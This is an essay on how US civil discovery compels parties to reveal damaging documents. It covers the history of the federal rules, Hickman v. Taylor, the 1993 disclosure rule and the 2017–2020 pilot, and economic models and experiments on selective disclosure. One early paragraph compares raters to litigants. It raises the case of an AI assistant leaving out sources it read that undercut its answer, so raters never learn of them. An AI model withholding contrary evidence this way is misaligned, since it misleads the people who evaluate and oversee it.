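# How Civil Courts Compel Parties to Produce Unfavorable Evidence, and What AI Raters Could Borrow

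## How courts make a party hand over documents

Discovery is the stage of a civil lawsuit in the United States in which each side can demand information from the other before trial. Civil lawsuits are disputes over money or rights, rather than criminal prosecutions, and many depend on documents. The documents that would decide a case are often held by the party they damage. An employer keeps the emails about why it fired someone, and a drug company keeps the results of a clinical trial that went badly. The person suing may not know that these records exist. An *adverse document* is one that damages the case of the party holding it or supports the opponent's.

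Courts have two ways to make a party reveal unfavorable documents. They can require each party to hand over or list certain documents without waiting for a request, which American lawyers call *disclosure* (in England the word covers the whole process). They can also let the opponent demand documents. The *requesting party* describes what it wants, and the *producing party* must search its files and hand over what it finds.

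It is not obvious whether courts should require parties to volunteer documents or let their opponents demand them. Parties know their own files, but they have the most to lose from thorough disclosure. Their opponents have a strong reason to search thoroughly, but they have never seen the files and may not know what to ask for. *Federal Discovery under the 2000 Amendments to Rule 26* (Allen, Price and Donison, 2002) compares the requesting party to someone looking for oil, who "may have to drill numerous dry holes" before striking anything unless the other side must reveal unfavorable information.

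In an invented case, a company's industrial valve bursts, and the plaintiff (the party who sues) claims that it was defective. The company holds 100,000 documents. Of these, 1,000 are relevant, and 20 of those are damaging to the company, such as test reports on cracked valves and engineers' emails about them. The company expects to pay $2 million if the 20 stay hidden and $5 million if they come out, so hiding them would save it $3 million. A plaintiff who could pull 500 documents at random from the company's files would have only about a one in ten chance of seeing any of the 20.

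*Raters*, the people or models that score an AI assistant's answers for training or evaluation, are in a similar position because they see the sources that the assistant chooses to show. If the assistant leaves out something it read that undercuts its answer, raters may never find out.

### A federal case, stage by stage

Rules 26 to 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which apply to civil cases in federal trial courts, govern most of the procedures described below. The University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* reprints their current text.

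The valve maker's first duty is to keep records that may matter to the case, including *electronically stored information* such as emails, chats and files. This duty begins when the company expects litigation, even if no one has filed a suit. In practice, its lawyers send employees a *litigation hold*, an instruction to stop deleting such records, and have someone turn off the system that wipes old mailboxes. If the company destroys, alters or loses evidence it had a duty to keep, lawyers call that *spoliation*.

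After the plaintiff files, the two sides must meet to discuss what each must preserve, the form in which they will exchange digital records, and the subjects on which they want information. With few exceptions, neither side may demand anything from the other before this conference. Within 14 days after it, each side makes its *initial disclosures* under Rule 26(a)(1) without waiting for a request. These cover only the witnesses and documents that a party may use to support its own case, along with damages calculations and insurance policies, so the valve maker can leave out all 20 damaging documents without breaking any rule.

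To get the 20, the plaintiff must serve a request for production under Rule 34 that describes each item or category "with reasonable particularity". A request for all tests of this valve model since 2015 would probably be specific enough, but a request for everything in the company's files would not. The plaintiff need not know that any particular document exists. It can ask for anything relevant to either side's claims or defenses, even if a judge would not admit it at trial, subject to privilege and to *proportionality*, the requirement that the burden of producing evidence fit its likely value and the stakes of the case. The valve maker then has 30 days to respond. If it objects, it must give its reasons and state whether it is holding anything back because of the objection, so the plaintiff can tell whether there is withheld material to dispute.

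Next the valve maker searches its own files. The rules help the plaintiff least at this step, because Rules 26 to 37 prescribe no search method. Unless the two sides agree otherwise or a judge steps in, the company's lawyers decide which employees' mailboxes to open, which search terms to run and who reads the results. A search's *recall* is the share of all relevant documents that it finds. If the company's search finds 700 of the 1,000, its recall is 70 percent, and the plaintiff has no direct way of knowing whether the missing 300 include the 20.

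A lawyer must sign the response to a document request, certifying that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, it is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable. The signer of an initial disclosure must certify, by the same standard, that it is complete and correct, but the signer of a response to a request does not have to certify completeness. The company must correct a response once it learns that the response was materially incomplete, but this helps only if somebody at the company keeps looking for documents.

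The lawyers reading the search results also withhold anything covered by *privilege*, a legal right to keep certain communications from the other side, chiefly those seeking or giving legal advice. They list and describe what they withheld in a *privilege log*, so the plaintiff can challenge their decisions without seeing the contents. A judge can settle the dispute by *in camera review*, reading the document in private or having an appointee do so.

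Suppose the plaintiff receives 600 documents and thinks there must be more. It must first try in good faith to settle the matter with the other side, and certify to the court that it did. Then it may file a motion to compel, asking the judge to order production. The judge must treat an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer. The side that loses the motion normally pays what the other side spent on arguing it, unless the loser's position was substantially justified. The valve maker can move for a protective order to resist an oppressive request or keep a trade secret from getting out. A motion to compel depends on the plaintiff noticing a gap, and a production of 600 documents that omits the 20 may look normal.

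If a party disobeys a judge's order, Rule 37 allows the judge to treat disputed facts as proved, bar a defense, or enter judgment for the plaintiff. A separate part of the rule covers lost digital records. It allows the harshest sanctions only if the judge finds *intent to deprive*, meaning that the party meant to keep the evidence from its opponent. One of those sanctions is an *adverse inference*, a conclusion that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it.

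Other tools help the plaintiff work out what to ask for and what the answers mean. Interrogatories are written questions that the other party must answer under oath. The plaintiff can use them to find out who tested the valve and where the results went, but can ask at most 25 without agreement or the court's permission. Depositions are spoken examinations under oath, normally limited to one day of seven hours, in which the plaintiff's lawyer can question an engineer about a test report the engineer wrote. Subpoenas can require outsiders to produce documents, such as a laboratory that tested the valve under contract and kept its own copy of the results.

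### Where the power to demand came from

Anyone suing a valve maker in federal court in 1930 would have had almost none of these tools. *Fishing Expeditions Allowed* (Subrin, 1998), a history of the discovery rules, gives several reasons. At common law a party could not testify or force the opponent to testify, so there was little point in questioning the person who knew most. Lawyers feared that a litigant who learned the other side's case in advance would invent testimony to defeat it. Many people also found it distasteful that anyone should have to help an opponent prepare.

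Federal procedure at that time had two branches. Claims for damages, like the valve suit, were heard "at law", where a statute of 1789 let judges order a party to produce its papers. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the statute covered production only at trial. In "equity", the branch for injunctions and similar orders, a party could get papers before trial, but only after the opponent had admitted having them. This was little help to a party that only suspected a document existed. Edson Sunderland, the Michigan law professor who later drafted the modern discovery rules, also complained that judges let a party seek evidence supporting its own case but never the evidence supporting its opponent's.

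Some states allowed more discovery. George Ragland, who had worked as a researcher at Sunderland's university, surveyed state practice in 1932 and found lawyers enthusiastic wherever discovery was broad. He also recorded that a party in one Massachusetts case filed 2,258 interrogatories, and that lawyers everywhere complained that written answers were too evasive to be of much use. Opponents called discovery a "fishing expedition".

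Sunderland began drafting in 1935 and included every device that Subrin could find in use in any American state. He told his committee that no single state had them all. He thought discovery would discourage perjury, contrary to the old fear, because a party that has committed itself under oath before trial finds it hard to change its story later. The rules took effect on September 16, 1938, according to the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*.

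Sunderland's first draft included a proposal, later dropped, that would have let a party require its opponent to list all the relevant documents it knew of and who held each one. In the valve case, the plaintiff could have asked one general question and received a list that ought to have included the 20. The bar protested. Martin Conboy, a New York lawyer, wrote that the rule "goes a long way towards asking a lawyer to prepare his adversary's case". Members of the drafting committee also had doubts about how anyone would decide which documents to list, how many there might be, and what the penalty should be for leaving one out. The doubt about the penalty seems well founded. Under the draft, a party that failed to list a document could not use it as evidence, which would not deter a valve maker from hiding its own test failures, since it would not want to use them anyway.

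So the committee dropped the list and kept the power to demand documents. Under the 1938 version of Rule 34, a party had to show a judge good cause and get a court order before it could inspect anything. Later amendments removed the need for an order and widened what a party could ask for.

The best-known defense of the new system came in *Hickman v. Taylor*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1947. A tugboat had sunk in the Delaware River, and five of its nine crew had drowned. The owners' lawyer took signed statements from the survivors. A dead seaman's representative sued the owners and demanded copies. Justice Frank Murphy, writing for the Court, began by broadly endorsing discovery. He wrote that the cry of "fishing expedition" could no longer stop a party from inquiring into the facts behind an opponent's case, because "mutual knowledge of all the relevant facts gathered by both parties"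 is essential to proper litigation. Either side may therefore make the other give up the facts it has. Murphy reasoned, roughly, that a court could already compel a party to reveal facts at trial, and that discovery makes this happen earlier, so that both sides can prepare or settle on the same information and neither wins by surprise.

The party demanding the documents still lost. He could question the survivors himself, and they had already testified at a public hearing, so he could get the facts without the other lawyer's preparation. Murphy also worried that lawyers would stop writing things down if opponents could read their files. Lawyers now call this protection *work product*, and Michael Blasie notes in the *DePaul Law Review* that amendments added it to the federal rules only several decades later. Under the current Rule 26, a party can get such material only by showing that it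 has a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship.

Under *Hickman*, the plaintiff has a strong claim to the valve maker's test reports, because the company's engineers wrote them in the ordinary course of business and the plaintiff cannot get the same facts by interviewing a witness whose name it does not know. The plaintiff has almost no claim to the notes that the company's lawyer made while talking to the engineers.

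Mutual knowledge fits poorly with the rest of the American system, though, in which each side's lawyer is supposed to fight for the client. Allen and colleagues write that discovery aims to have each party eventually reveal everything relevant, including information that is devastating to its own case, so a lawyer who complies fully can lose a case they have an ethical duty to try to win. They add that litigators can resent this "at a deep level". In the valve case, the company's lawyers owe it that loyalty and also choose the search terms.

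## Whether a party will volunteer damaging evidence

A lawyer loyal to the valve maker might still advise it to disclose the 20 damaging documents if hiding them would look worse. In the hypothetical case, hiding them saves $3 million only because nobody draws a conclusion from the company's silence. Economists have worked out what happens when the other side does, and call the result *unraveling*.

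Suppose a company's files determine the strength of its defense, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The company knows the value and can prove it at no cost by showing the files. It can also keep quiet, but it cannot fake anything. The judge assumes a silent company has the average strength of all the companies that would keep quiet, and every company wants to look as strong as possible.

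If every company stays silent, the judge puts each one at 50. Every company above 50 then gains by showing its files. Once they have all done so, the silent companies lie between 0 and 50, and the judge puts them at 25. Now the companies between 25 and 50 gain by disclosing. The average of those still silent falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only a company at 0 has no reason to disclose. If the valve maker is at 30, it stays silent while the judge puts silent companies at 50. Once the judge puts them at 25, it does better to hand over the cracked-valve tests and prove that it is a 30.

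Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981, and Milgrom and John Roberts developed it in 1986. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman has information about his product, and buyers expect anything he withholds to be unfavorable. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, quote the economist George Akerlof applying the same logic to car insurers that offer tracking devices. Careful drivers accept the device to get a lower premium, premiums rise for everyone else, and people who refuse it may eventually be unable to find insurance.

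If courts worked like this, discovery would be almost unnecessary, because only companies with the worst possible files would hide them, and everyone would know it.

### When a party may have nothing to show

A silent company may have no documents. The valve maker could claim that it never tested the valves, and the judge might be unable to check. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's later earnings. He argued that they can do this because shareholders cannot be sure they have any such information. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) makes the more general point that unraveling fails when the receiver does not know how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has none.

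How much hiding this allows is easy to work out in a simple case. Let strength run from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and let q be the chance that a company has no document. A company without documents is otherwise ordinary, so its strength averages 1/2. Suppose that companies with documents stay silent if their strength is below some cut-off t. The silent companies then include a share q that have nothing, with average strength 1/2, and a share (1 − q)t that are hiding something, with average strength t/2. The judge's estimate of a silent company is the average over both groups:

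v = [q/2 + (1 − q)t²/2] / [q + (1 − q)t]

A company exactly at the cut-off gets t if it speaks and v if it does not. At the cut-off these must be equal, since otherwise companies just above or just below it would change their minds. Setting v = t and multiplying out gives

(1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√q − q)/(1 − q) = √q/(1 + √q).

When q is 0.25, √q is 0.5 and t is 0.5/1.5, or one third. Out of 100 companies, 25 have no documents. Of the other 75, the weakest third, another 25, hide what they have. The judge sees 50 silent companies, half averaging 50 on the original scale and half averaging about 17, and puts each at 33. The valve maker at 30 now withholds its test reports, because disclosing them would lower the judge's estimate from 33 to 30.

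Hiding by other companies hurts those that really have no documents, since the judge would value them at 50 if nobody were hiding. Even a small chance that a company lacks documents lets a much larger share of the others hide. If one company in 100 lacks documents, the weakest 9 percent of the rest can hide, and if four in 100 lack them, the weakest 17 percent can. A duty to keep records, with a penalty for losing them, therefore helps partly by making "we have no such document" harder to believe.

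### Other ways unraveling fails

The valve maker must also be able to prove what it says. According to *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023), several earlier papers found that unraveling fails when some senders have no message that distinguishes them from all the others. The valve maker is in roughly this position, because a test report can prove that a test took place and what the result was, but no document can prove that the company has handed over every report.

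Unraveling also needs a receiver who responds to small differences. The imaginary judge rated a company at 30 above one at 25, but many decisions in a lawsuit are yes or no. Suppose a jury finds for the company whenever it believes the defense is stronger than 40. If every company keeps quiet, the jury estimates each defense at 50 and finds for all of them. A company at 90 gains nothing by speaking, because it wins anyway, and a company at 30 wins only because the others are silent too. According to *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), earlier studies had shown that yes-or-no decisions like this can let a sender withhold information, though little was known about which facts stay hidden.

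The receiver also has to know that there is something to disclose. A plaintiff who has never heard of the company's second valve design will not notice that the company's documents omit it. Discovery has the same serious problem, because Rule 34 requires the plaintiff to describe what it wants.

### Do people distrust silence enough?

Several groups of economists have tested unraveling with paid volunteers. They mainly found that people disclose less than the theory predicts, partly because others do not punish silence enough.

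In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) randomly paired people in each round of an experiment. One person, the sender, held private information, and the other, the receiver, had to act without seeing it unless the sender chose to show it. Senders showed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. The experimenters also asked players what they expected, and found that senders who withheld a lot did so because they thought receivers would judge them leniently. On average, those senders were right. Many receivers were too trusting when senders showed them nothing, unless they got repeated feedback on how they had done. A juror normally decides one case and never learns what a silent party was withholding, so jurors largely lack the feedback that helped receivers in the experiment.

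Gullible receivers cannot be the whole explanation, however. In an experiment that Benndorf, Kübler and Normann published in 2015, participants played workers who could pay to reveal their productivity to an employer. A computer set the wages. It paid each worker who stayed silent the average productivity of all the silent workers, so gullible employers could not inflate their pay. Theory predicted that 83.3 percent would reveal, but only slightly more than 50 percent did in the main version.

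Benndorf and colleagues think the workers did not reason far enough ahead. In the example above, a company at 80 gains by speaking even if everyone else is silent, but a company at 5 gains only if almost everyone above it speaks too, which it has to work out in advance. Their 2025 experiment made this easier by giving some groups five minutes to watch one another's decisions on screen and change their own as often as they liked. Some groups also faced a lower cost of revealing. Each change raised the disclosure rate, although the statistical support for one of them was weak, and with both changes 95 percent revealed. A company being sued cannot watch a group of similar defendants decide, so I would not expect disclosure in lawsuits to come close to that figure.

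In these games each sender has one fact to show or hide, but the valve maker can hand over hundreds of relevant documents while keeping back the 20. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the sender can choose which evidence to show. The sender knew whether the true state was high or low and held noisy evidence about it. The sender could show at most one piece in some versions and at most three in others, and held either just that many pieces, 10 pieces or 50 pieces. The receiver tried to guess the truth, and the sender wanted the guess to be as high as possible.

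When senders had no surplus evidence to choose from, they often concealed bad evidence, as in earlier experiments. With a large stock, they almost stopped concealing and showed their best pieces instead. Receivers became more skeptical as the stock grew, but their guesses were too high in every version of the experiment. They misjudged concealed evidence and selected evidence by about the same amount, but selection misled them more overall because it was much more common. When the truth was unfavorable, a minority of senders held back favorable evidence that would have misled the receiver.

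Farina and colleagues conclude that forcing senders to show a fixed amount of evidence does little when they have plenty to choose from. If the valve maker had to produce 100 relevant documents but could choose which ones, the rule would catch none of the 20. Receivers in the experiment also knew how much evidence the sender had, which a plaintiff usually does not. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a similar weakness in receivers, who did not become more suspicious about a sender's other attributes when the sender revealed only one, although senders expected them to.

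Kirchsteiger, Lenaerts and Suchon found a contrary result in a game where one player decided whether to trust a stranger, who then chose whether to cooperate. Letting strangers choose whether to reveal their past behavior worked as well as forcing them to, because those with good records came forward. This surprised the experimenters, given the earlier literature. It may have happened because a player's past behavior is a single, obvious thing to ask about, unlike the contents of a company's files.

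### What a power to demand adds, and what it costs

Economists have also modeled lawsuits directly. In these models, the two sides bargain before trial. Each would rather settle than pay for a trial, but private information makes it harder for them to agree.

*Sharing of Information Prior to Settlement or Litigation* (Shavell, 1989) models disputes in which only the plaintiff knows how much they could expect to win. Plaintiffs with strong claims reveal them and settle for more than they would have got by staying silent. Those with weaker claims stay silent and also settle. Some plaintiffs stay silent even though disclosure is free, because the defendant may offer enough to satisfy the strongest of them, who then has no reason to disclose.

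In Sobel's *An Analysis of Discovery Rules* (1989), a defendant with private information makes a settlement offer. If the plaintiff refuses it, the law either does or does not force the defendant to disclose that information, at some cost. The plaintiff then makes a final demand, and if the defendant refuses, they go to trial. Sobel finds that if disclosure costs anything at all, the defendant never volunteers it, even if its records are clean. Because the plaintiff makes the final demand, it can ask for whatever the defendant would lose at trial. The defendant therefore pays the same whether or not it has shown its records, and volunteering them only adds expense.

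An invented example illustrates the effect of compulsion. Suppose the valve maker's records are equally likely to be clean or bad, and the plaintiff's injury is equally likely to be mild or serious. At trial, the company expects to lose $2 million with clean records and a mild injury, $4 million with bad records and a serious injury, and $3 million otherwise. A trial would cost the two sides $500,000 in total.

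Without discovery, the plaintiff does not know whether the company's records are clean or bad. Her best strategy is to demand what only a company with bad records would pay, which is $3 million for a mild injury and $4 million for a serious one. A company with clean records always refuses, since it would lose less at trial. A company with bad records pays the $3 million but refuses the $4 million two times out of three, because if it always paid $4 million, plaintiffs with mild injuries would demand that too. Two thirds of cases end in trial.

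When discovery is compulsory and the cost of complying is modest, the plaintiff can base her demand on what the defendant's records show. Every plaintiff with a mild injury settles. Defendants still refuse the demands of seriously injured plaintiffs two times out of three, for the same reason as before, so one third of cases go to trial. In Sobel's model, compulsory discovery helps plaintiffs and hurts defendants, whatever the defendants' records contain.

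A party that can demand documents can also impose costs on its opponent. If a search would cost the valve maker $400,000, it might pay $300,000 to avoid it, even to someone whose claim is worthless. Sobel shows that when disclosure is compulsory and expensive enough, an uninjured plaintiff can extract a settlement, provided that some plaintiffs really are injured and the company cannot tell them apart. Without compulsory disclosure, the uninjured plaintiff gets nothing in his model, because the company knows she would drop the case rather than go to trial. Requests can be excessive even when nobody intends harm, because a plaintiff who does not pay for the search has a reason to ask for a document worth $5,000 to her case even if finding it costs the company $50,000.

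These models leave out much of what makes discovery hard. Sobel acknowledges that his results depend on details such as who makes the last offer. In his model, discovery costs the plaintiff nothing and always reveals everything, whereas a real plaintiff has to work out the right questions to ask. He also warns that more settlements do not prove that settlements are better, since a court could get more of them just by making trials more expensive.

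### What to expect from each kind of rule

If the law imposes no duty to disclose, parties with strong cases are likely to show their evidence and parties with weak cases are likely to withhold theirs, especially when it is plausible that no records exist. Initial disclosures in American federal courts require parties to volunteer only the evidence that supports their own case. This rule probably changes little, because parties would want to use that evidence anyway.

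In the models, a duty to volunteer adverse documents helps only to the extent that someone can detect and punish a breach. If parties comply well even when breaches are hard to detect, the models leave something out, perhaps lawyers' professional standards or the reluctance to mislead that Farina and colleagues saw in some of their senders.

Letting the opponent demand documents should bring out more damaging evidence and lead to more settlements, on terms that favor the party asking. It should also raise costs and let some plaintiffs with weak claims extract payments. It should work worst when the requester does not know what documents exist. The cases that reach trial will be a poor guide to these effects. In Sobel's model, every plaintiff who goes to trial under compulsory discovery has a strong claim, so plaintiffs would do well at trial even if discovery had not helped the others.

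Giving the power to a judge should remove the temptation to run up an opponent's costs, since the judge gains nothing from a long search. But the judge would know even less than the plaintiff about where to look, and would have less reason to keep looking.

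## Disclosure without a request in the United States

From December 1993 to December 2000, parties in American federal courts had a duty to volunteer adverse documents. A pilot program revived a stronger version of the duty in two districts from 2017 to 2020. Economic models suggest that such a duty does little unless somebody can detect a breach. The American experience gives some idea of whether parties obeyed and whether their opponents learned anything they would not have found by asking.

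### The 1993 rule

The 1993 version of Rule 26(a)(1) required each party to name everyone likely to have information relevant to "disputed facts alleged with particularity in the pleadings", the opening papers in which each side sets out its claims and defenses. Each party also had to hand over the documents it held that were relevant to those facts, or describe them by category and location. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, the group of judges, lawyers and professors that drafts changes to the rules, explained in its notes that a party had to name these witnesses whether or not their testimony would help its case.

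The valve maker's duty to disclose would depend on the wording of the plaintiff's complaint. If she alleged that the valve burst because its casting was too thin, the company would have to identify its records on the casting's strength, including the tests that went badly. If she alleged only that the valve was defective, the company would have to disclose much less. The committee discussed almost this same situation, and wrote that a vague claim about a product with many parts should not force the maker to identify every person and document involved in designing and building it. So the plaintiff still had to know enough to make a specific allegation, and a second valve design that she had never heard of would probably stay hidden.

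Even if her complaint was specific, she might not receive the 20 damaging documents. The company could instead describe them as "test records for this valve, held by the engineering department", and she would then need to make a Rule 34 request to read them. The description would still help her, because the company could not easily claim later that it had never tested the valve.

A party that failed to disclose something usually lost the right to use it as evidence. The penalty had the same weakness as the one in Sunderland's abandoned draft of the 1930s, but this time the drafters saw it. They conceded in their notes that exclusion would not deter a party from hiding what helps its opponent, and they pointed to other penalties, such as treating facts as proved or telling the jury about the failure to disclose. A judge could impose these only after a hearing, which would not happen unless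 somebody noticed the omission.

### Scalia's dissent and the reply to it

When the Supreme Court sent the amendment to Congress in April 1993, Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined on this point by Justices Clarence Thomas and David Souter. He argued that American courts rely on opposing lawyers to develop the facts, and that the new duty would put an "intolerable strain" on a lawyer's obligation to represent the client and not assist the other side. Lawyers would have to volunteer damaging information under a standard that required a good deal of judgment.

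Scalia also expected the rule to create extra work. Parties would still use ordinary discovery, and they would now also argue about whether a fact was disputed, whether the complaint had alleged it with enough particularity, and whether the other side had disclosed enough. Finally, he thought it imprudent to change the whole federal system before seeing the results of tests Congress had already ordered. Those tests covered new case management methods in a number of districts, with results due a few years later.

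The standard reply is that discovery already requires parties to produce the same material. A lawyer who receives a proper request for the valve tests must hand over the unfavorable ones, and few people think this betrays the client. On this view, the 1993 rule only saved the plaintiff from having to ask. The committee described the rule's purpose similarly, as speeding up the exchange of basic information and cutting the paperwork needed to request it.

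This reply weakens the case for the rule as well as the case against it. If requests would bring out the same documents anyway, the duty puts little new strain on lawyers but gives their opponents little except speed. If the duty reaches documents that nobody would have requested, it is more valuable, but Scalia's objection is also stronger. Part of his objection applies in either case, because a lawyer making a disclosure has to work out unprompted which documents matter to the other side, while a lawyer answering a request decides whether a document fits a category the opponent wrote.

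The House of Representatives passed a bill in November 1993 to remove the disclosure duty, but the Senate did not act on it and the rule took effect the next month. The rule was national, but each district could opt out or substitute its own version, individual judges could order otherwise, and the two sides in a case could agree to skip disclosure.

### What lawyers reported in 1997

The rules committee asked the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, to study how this was working. For *Discovery and Disclosure Practice, Problems, and Proposals for Change*, Willging, Shapard and colleagues (1997) sent questionnaires to 2,000 attorneys in 1,000 closed civil cases. They excluded cases that ended within 60 days and types of case that rarely involve discovery, such as student loan collections. They received 1,178 replies, a response rate of 59 percent.

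Of the attorneys whose cases had any discovery or disclosure, 58 percent had given or received initial disclosures. More than a third of the attorneys who took part in disclosure had litigated in a district classified as having opted out. Both findings surprised the researchers. Disclosure seldom replaced ordinary discovery, since 89 percent of the attorneys who reported disclosure also reported other kinds of discovery. Scalia was therefore right that the duty would mostly add to the existing system.

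He seems to have been wrong about the fights disclosure would cause. Far more attorneys thought it had reduced expense, delay, the amount of discovery and the number of disputes than thought it had increased them. Many more also thought it had made the procedure and outcome fairer than less fair. Few reported motions to compel or other side disputes about the disclosures.

On the other hand, 37 percent of those who took part in disclosure reported at least one problem with it. The most common was incomplete disclosure, which 19 percent reported. That figure reflects only the omissions that attorneys noticed. An attorney could notice that a disclosure named no engineers, but would have had trouble noticing that it described only nine of the company's ten categories of test records.

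Attorneys' opinions about cost and speed may also be unreliable. In *Discovery Management*, Kakalik, Hensler and colleagues (1998) found that lawyers' impressions of whether a procedure had saved time or money did not always match measured results, and warned that opinion surveys tend to lean positive. Their data came from the trials that Scalia had wanted to wait for. The Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990 required ten federal districts to adopt a set of case management principles, including encouraging voluntary exchanges of information, and the research organization RAND, where they worked, compared these districts with ten others. RAND's study of discovery drew on 5,222 cases filed in 1992 and 1993 and concentrated on the 1,624 that lasted longer than nine months. About half of ordinary civil cases last that long, but these cases account for 80 percent of the hours lawyers spend on discovery.

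Kakalik and colleagues measured cost by the total hours that lawyers worked on a case. Discovery hours alone could mislead, because a disclosure rule may shift work out of discovery without reducing it. If the valve maker's lawyers spend 40 hours searching for documents to disclose instead of 40 hours searching for documents the other side requested, discovery hours fall but the client saves nothing. The RAND cases are better evidence about the districts' local plans than about the national rule, because plaintiffs filed almost all of them before the rule took effect.

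Willging and colleagues tested the attorneys' beliefs with statistical models that adjusted for differences between cases. The results supported the belief that disclosure was associated with shorter cases, but not the belief that it lowered clients' costs.

### The 2000 amendment

Most attorneys in the 1997 survey wanted one national rule, but they disagreed about what it should be. A large majority of those who had used disclosure wanted to keep it, and a large majority of those from districts that had opted out did not want it at all. Lawyers may have come to favor disclosure by using it, or the districts that kept it may have been those whose lawyers already favored it.

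The amendment that took effect in December 2000 was a compromise. It made initial disclosure a national duty by removing the districts' power to opt out, but it also narrowed that duty to its present form, which does not require parties to disclose adverse documents.

The change also made the penalty effective. Barring a party from using evidence it failed to disclose works well when the party must disclose only the evidence it wants to use. The valve maker now has a strong reason to disclose the test reports that favor its valve.

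### The pilot of 2017 to 2020

Brooke Coleman, a law professor at Seattle University, later reviewed the fights over federal discovery reform in a brief. According to ACS (2018), the lawyers' organization that published it, plaintiffs' and defense lawyers disagreed about what was wrong with past reforms but often agreed that there was too little evidence to justify them. Coleman saw some hope in two pilot projects, one of which brought back the disclosure of unfavorable information.

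The Mandatory Initial Discovery Pilot ran in the federal districts of Arizona and Northern Illinois. Participating judges issued a standing order that replaced the usual initial disclosures. Each party had to identify the people and documents it believed might be relevant to any party's claims or defenses, whether or not it planned to use them. It generally had to do so within about 30 days of the defendant's answer to the complaint.

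This duty was wider than the 1993 one because it did not depend on how precisely the plaintiff had worded her allegations. The certification was also stricter, requiring the party itself to sign under oath that its response was complete and correct after a reasonable inquiry. To hide the cracked-valve tests, someone at the valve maker would have had to swear to a list that omitted them.

Lee and Cantone (2022) evaluated the pilot for the Federal Judicial Center in *Mandatory Initial Discovery Pilot Final Report*, using court records, a closer study of a sample of dockets and a survey of attorneys.

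| | Arizona | Northern Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the pilot | 5,078 | 12,133 |
| Share of the district's ordinary civil cases | 89% | 63% |
| Sampled cases with an answer in which parties made the required responses | 77% | 62% |
| Plaintiffs' attorneys who agreed that the pilot brought out information unlikely to have been requested | 24% | 19% |
| Defense attorneys who agreed | 18% | 12% |

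Illinois had the lower share because several of its judges stayed out or took part only in a limited way. Its lawyers also complained more. Many objected to preparing responses in cases that a judge might soon dismiss, and a survey released by the Chicago chapter of the Federal Bar Association in May 2018 was notably negative. In December 2018 a rule change gave judges more discretion to pause the duty while they considered a motion to dismiss. *All Good Things Must Come to an End* (2020), a notice to clients from the law firm Fennemore, reports that Arizona's judges ended the pilot on schedule and exempted cases filed after May 1, 2020.

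### Did the pilot make cases shorter?

Lee and Cantone's headline result is about speed. They compared pilot cases with other civil cases filed between January 2014 and March 12, 2020 in the two pilot districts and in two similar ones, the Southern District of New York and the Eastern District of California. They used a method from medical research, Cox regression, which treats a case like a patient and its closing like a death. The method estimates how much a treatment, here the pilot, raises or lowers the chance that a case still open on a given day will close on that day:

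chance of closing = baseline chance × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a feature of the case, such as the district or the type of claim, and each b is the estimated effect of that feature. For the pilot, x is 1 if the standing order appears in the docket and 0 if not, and b was 0.289. Since e^0.289 is about 1.33, pilot cases were 33 percent more likely to close at any given time than otherwise similar cases. If the chance of closing stayed the same from day to day, pilot cases would last 1/1.33 as long on average, which is about 25 percent less time, not 33 percent less.

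The result depends on how the model accounts for the pandemic. Many pilot cases were still open when the national emergency began on March 13, 2020, and courts slowed down. Lee and Cantone therefore added a control variable, the natural logarithm of the number of days a case had been open on that date, with zero for any case that had already closed. Without this control, the pilot's estimated effect reversed, and pilot cases appeared to take longer.

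Some adjustment for the pandemic is clearly necessary, but this one probably overstates the pilot's benefit. The control has an estimated effect of −0.228, and a case that had been open for 365 days when the emergency began has a value of 5.9. The model therefore multiplies that case's chance of closing by e^(−0.228 × 5.9), or about 0.26. A 74 percent reduction would be remarkable, and the model appears to apply it to the case's whole life, including the year before the pandemic. Much of the estimated effect must come from how the variable is defined. It marks a case as slow because the case was still open, which is close to the outcome the model is meant to explain.

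The problem affects pilot and ordinary cases unequally. Pilot cases that closed before the emergency lasted at most 34 months, because the earliest began in May 2017. Ordinary cases from 2014 could last six years and still count as closed before the emergency. Among cases closed before the emergency, which are coded zero on the control, the pilot cases would therefore tend to look quicker even if the pilot had no effect. Ordinary cases filed in the same months as the pilot cases face the same cut-off, so including them reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. A comparison limited to cases filed in the same months would be more convincing. The estimate's narrow margin of error, from 31 to 36 percent, does not account for this kind of bias.

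The pilot may still have shortened cases, but a shorter case would not show that the plaintiff saw more adverse documents. The model counts a case as a pilot case even if nobody responded, and Lee and Cantone argue that the coming obligation to respond probably led some parties to settle early. A valve maker that settles to avoid swearing to a list of its test reports ends the lawsuit quickly and keeps the reports private. The plaintiff may get a better settlement because the company is worried about what it would have to list, or a worse one because she settles before learning about the 20.

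### Did the pilot bring out anything new?

The survey item in the last two rows of the table comes closest to the question left open in 1993, whether a duty to volunteer documents brings out ones that requests would miss. Most attorneys did not think the duty had done so. In both districts, plaintiffs' attorneys agreed more often than defense attorneys that it had, as one would expect if companies and employers hold most of the documents and plaintiffs' attorneys receive them.

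The simplest explanation is that lawyers already request nearly everything. Any competent lawyer suing a valve maker will ask for its tests of the valve. If the pilot delivered those tests a few months sooner, the lawyer would truthfully report that everything it brought out would likely have been requested anyway. Defenders of the 1993 rule had claimed this, and many routine lawsuits probably work this way.

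Another explanation is that parties did not comply. In the docket sample, the required responses were missing from 23 percent of Arizona cases and 38 percent of Illinois cases, even though a defendant had answered the complaint. Attorneys reported even less compliance, with only about half saying the parties had made all the required exchanges and another 8 or 9 percent saying only one side had responded. Arizona had both more responses and more attorneys who thought they had learned something extra, which fits this explanation, but two districts are too few to show much.

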